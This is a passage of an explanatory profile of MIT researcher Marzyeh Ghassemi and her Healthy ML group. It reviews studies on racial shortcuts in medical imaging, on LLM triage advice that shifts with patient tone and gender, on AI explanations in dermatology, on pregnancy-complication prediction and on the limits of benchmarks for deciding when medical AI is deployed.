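Ghassemi also leads a working group in the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American association that develops guidance on using AI responsibly in medicine. In its early years, CHAI set out to build a national framework to make health AI more transparent and trustworthy. The US Food and Drug Administration, the National Institutes of Health and the federal office for health information technology joined as observers.

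By July 2026 the coalition had nearly 3,000 member organizations, including 218 health systems, according to CHAI's *Who we are*. About three-quarters of the members came from industry, so companies that make or sell medical AI have a large presence in a group that writes guidance for it. The role gives Ghassemi a chance to bring her research on unequal errors to the hospitals and companies that decide how to test these products.

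## What has the Healthy ML group found, and what does Ghassemi argue from it?

Since returning to MIT, Ghassemi has looked for the causes of the unequal errors she found in Toronto and studied how people act on a model's advice. She and her colleagues have found that models can recognize a patient's race from an X-ray, and that some language models change their medical advice when only the patient's tone changes. She argues that a model's high test score is a poor reason to start using it on patients.

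### Race and shortcuts in medical images

The models in the underdiagnosis study used only X-rays, yet they missed disease more often in some racial groups than in others. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), an international team that included Ghassemi and Celi, trained networks to predict self-reported race from images alone and tested them on images from other sources. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

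Doctors cannot generally recognize a patient's race from medical images, and the team could not find what the networks were relying on to do so. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and breast density and the mix of diseases each reached 0.61. The networks also recognized race in cropped and noisy images, so developers cannot easily edit the signal out.

The danger is that a model uses race as a shortcut. Ghassemi gave an example in an April 2026 interview with GBH, a Boston broadcaster. Black Americans often get health care later than others, so their pneumonia may be more advanced by the time of their first X-ray. A model trained on those images can learn to predict pneumonia in Black patients only when they are much sicker.

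Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), including Ghassemi, looked for such shortcuts in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays and in images of the skin and eyes. They then froze each network and trained a small extra layer to predict the patient's age, sex or race from the network's internal features. The more accurate these predictions were, the larger the gaps between groups in the network's error rates tended to be.

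Glocker, Jones and colleagues had already questioned this kind of inference in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). If an extra layer can predict race from a network's features, those features must contain information about race, but the part of the network that predicts disease may not use it. When they resampled the test patients to even out differences in age and disease rates, some of the gap in error rates disappeared. The 2024 result is a correlation across many models, so it makes shortcuts more plausible but does not rule out that explanation.

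Yang and colleagues also tried to close the gaps, for example by penalizing features that reveal a patient's group. The corrections worked on new patients from the same source as the training data but often failed on images from elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to stay fairer at new sites. A hospital therefore can't rely on a supplier's fairness figures and has to measure the model's errors on its own patients, whether or not Glocker's team is right about the cause.

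Protecting privacy can make the imbalance worse. Healthy ML found that naive use of differential privacy reduced minority groups' influence over predictions in health tasks. Because the method reduces each patient's effect on the model, only large groups have enough patients to shape it.

### Tone, gender and triage

Large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots, can pick up a patient's gender or mood from the text. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested whether such details change medical advice when the symptoms stay the same. They used 200 patient descriptions, excluding conditions tied to one gender, such as prostate cancer.

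For half of the descriptions, a language model wrote four new versions: one with the patient's gender swapped, one with it removed, one with hedges such as "maybe", and one with "colorful" language such as "wow" and "really". For the other half, GPT-4 turned each case into a conversation between an AI doctor and an AI patient, and then into a summary. Including the originals, there were 800 texts.

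Four LLMs and 36 medical students answered three yes-or-no questions about each text: whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, and needed a test, referral or other medical resource. On average, the students recommended home care about 37 percentage points more often than the models. The models almost never recommended it, and they nearly always recommended tests or other resources.

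Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that gender and tone affected the models more than the students. Their measure, mutual information, captures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the rewrite. It is a poor choice here because it is always low when answers hardly vary. A model that orders tests for 98% of patients can score at most 0.14 bits, even if the rewrite never changes its answer. People who say yes half the time and change their answer in one case in ten would score 0.53 bits. The models' low scores may partly reflect their tendency to give everyone the same answer.

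The result for summaries is more convincing. When the students read an AI-written summary instead of the original, they recommended home care over 30% more often and tests or other resources 20% less often, while the models' recommendations barely changed. Different students read each version, which adds noise, but noise alone would not shift their answers so far in one direction. The summaries may have left out or played down symptoms, which matters because hospitals already use LLMs to summarize records.

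In September 2026, the group published a larger test with a better measure and more experienced readers. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 6,232 texts based on 1,954 cases and recruited ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. For 671 of the cases, three physicians judged each version, and their majority vote on the original text counted as the correct answer.

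On the original texts, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority vote 91.7% of the time, and individual physicians agreed with it 90.5% of the time. The physicians had an advantage because their own votes counted toward the majority. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when the patient used colorful language, and the accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5-32B, fell by 15.9. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, which could add to a clinic's workload.

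A change of tone can matter medically, since a doctor may reasonably want to see a patient who sounds distressed. The team therefore repeated the analysis with only the cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the rewrite. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Who answered | Overall | Manage at home | See a clinician | Tests or other resources |
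|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

DeepSeek's −0.7 is probably a misprint for −10.7, which would match its overall figure. The physicians' row had to be close to zero because the team chose cases on which the physicians were stable, so the finding is the models' losses, which vary widely.

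None of these models was among the strongest available by late 2026, so newer ones may have larger or smaller drops. More accurate models are not necessarily more stable, however, since MedGemma had the lowest accuracy on the original texts but changed the least.

### Explanations and the people who read them

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued against the common proposal to catch a model's mistakes by having it explain each answer. A heat map, for example, colors the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. It may highlight one area of a lung without showing whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same place. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume the model responded to what a doctor would look for. Ghassemi and her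 coauthors recommended thorough testing, including on patients from other hospitals, as a better basis for trust.

*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, tested AI explanations. An earlier version of the study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes how 623 members of the public each judged 12 skin images, deciding whether they showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They answered with and without advice from an AI that was right on ten images and wrong on two.

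Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, and some also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an LLM that can read images. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI advice. The table gives the change in percentage points for each type of advice.

| Advice shown to the public | All images | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
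| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With an LLM explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

LLM explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. They still gave the largest overall gain because this AI was right 83% of the time, though the overall differences between the four types were not statistically significant. If the effects stayed the same, LLM-explained advice would make people less accurate if the AI were right less than about 61% of the time. Ghassemi similarly told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the public did better mainly because "we were just able to train very good AI models for this setting".

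The study also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, in which they typed up to three possible diagnoses for each image. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. A prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and an LLM explanation by 17.7. The physicians did best with a prediction alone, as Zewe reports, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268).

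Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, but the physicians were right so rarely on their own that they had little accuracy to lose. Better evidence for the role of expertise is that 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI somewhat more than the physicians did.

The AI also seemed to make diagnosis more equal across skin tones. Xu and colleagues had trained it to perform similarly on light and dark skin. With its help, the accuracy gap fell from about 3.3 points to 1.7 for the public and from 4.6 to 2.9 for physicians.

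*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) partly defends explanations, while acknowledging that a heat map can mislead, for instance when the highlighted area also contains a ruler. The system it describes gives reasons that closely match those dermatologists use. These explanations increased clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but did not improve their diagnostic accuracy. Greater trust helps if doctors would otherwise ignore good advice, but does harm if the advice is wrong.

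Xu and colleagues found a more useful benefit. Physicians' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right with LLM explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). This is a reason not to dismiss explanations altogether, at least for doctors.

The timing of the AI's advice also mattered. Among physicians who received LLM explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw its advice before making their own diagnosis, though final accuracy was about the same in either order. Ghassemi worries about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong. Zewe suggests asking users for their own diagnosis first and then having the AI point out other possibilities.

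An earlier experiment by the group suggests that doctors may not resist a model's biased advice. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. When a biased model told them what to do, both groups chose the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When it only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased. Ghassemi therefore recommends advice that describes a patient's situation and leaves the decision to the clinician.

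### Predicting pregnancy complications

In the pregnancy research with Kaiser Permanente, published in *Nature Communications Health*, Parent, Ghassemi and their colleagues tried to find out which predictions hospitals could use now. They first reviewed more than 800 papers. Many earlier models needed specialized data or covered only narrowly selected patients, according to McCormick, and many identified an existing disease instead of predicting a new one.

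The team built its models from information that clinics already collect, such as age, blood tests and vital signs, along with education and social vulnerability. It used them to predict preeclampsia (a dangerous form of high blood pressure), stillbirth, gestational diabetes, gestational hypertension, preterm birth, placental abruption (when the placenta separates too early) and babies who are small for their stage of pregnancy.

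Parent considers the predictions of gestational diabetes, preeclampsia and gestational hypertension good enough to help patients at a reasonable cost. She contrasts them with predictions of birth outcomes, which seem to need more information than clinics routinely record. Even for those three conditions, past records can't show that a warning would lead to a healthier pregnancy. Testing that would require giving doctors the warnings and following what happens.

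### Test scores and readiness for use

Ghassemi wants that kind of evidence before hospitals adopt a model. *Position*, the 2026 ICML paper she co-wrote with Zhang, Jeong and colleagues, argues that developers should use benchmarks to find promising models but never to justify deploying one. It adds that many health AI systems that did well on past data have failed in practice, while some with modest scores have helped patients.

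Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the group's *Cell* paper on common failures, had helped document one such case. In 2021, Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. On the Michigan patients, the AUC was 0.63, and the model missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis.

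The best LLMs now answer medical exam questions at or above expert level. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 questions. The strongest models could reconstruct a quarter of the questions from the answer choices alone, which suggests they had seen those questions before. They were just as accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorization does not explain their scores. The scores still don't show whether the models can handle a real patient, who may describe symptoms badly or leave something out.

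In *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite a gap of 61 percentage points between performance in testing and in use. They attribute it more to unstated assumptions, such as that a patient will ask one clear question, than to poor benchmark design. Developers could test some of these assumptions and improve their benchmarks. Testing others, such as that a score is a good proxy for a patient's health, requires evidence from actual care. Raman and colleagues take a position close to Ghassemi's but give benchmarks a larger role.

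### What Ghassemi wants to change

Ghassemi told GBH that perfect health data will probably never exist, so developers should stop training models simply to copy what doctors did. She wants experts to go through records and mark which decisions were right. Developers could then train models on those decisions with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This would take a lot of expert time, and specialists would still often disagree about the right answer, as Gent points out.

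She also thinks hospitals too often choose AI to save money. Tools that write clinical notes take over tedious work, but she said that researchers who had measured the tools' effect on clinical behavior or patient outcomes had found no benefit. She would rather see AI used for things medicine does badly, such as finding breast cancer before symptoms appear or diagnosing endometriosis without a long wait. In remarks to the *Financial Times*, quoted in Community Jameel's *AI medical tools downplay symptoms in women and ethnic minorities*, she contrasted addressing such gaps with "adding an extra per cent to task performance" where doctors already do well.

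Ghassemi worries most about poor patients who use chatbots on their own. They may have no doctor to ask whether to follow the advice, she told the *Boston Globe*, as MIT News reports. The skin study supports part of her concern, since members of the public who always followed the AI had been less accurate without it (65.8%) than the rest (72.5%). But the study did not compare richer and poorer people, and AI advice improved the public's accuracy overall. A fairly reliable chatbot may still be better than no advice for someone who cannot see a doctor.

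Her main demand of hospitals and regulators is for prospective studies, in which researchers follow new patients while a model is in use. The ICML paper also calls for policies that reward developers for this kind of evidence. A company can now advertise a high exam score without showing that its model helped any patient.
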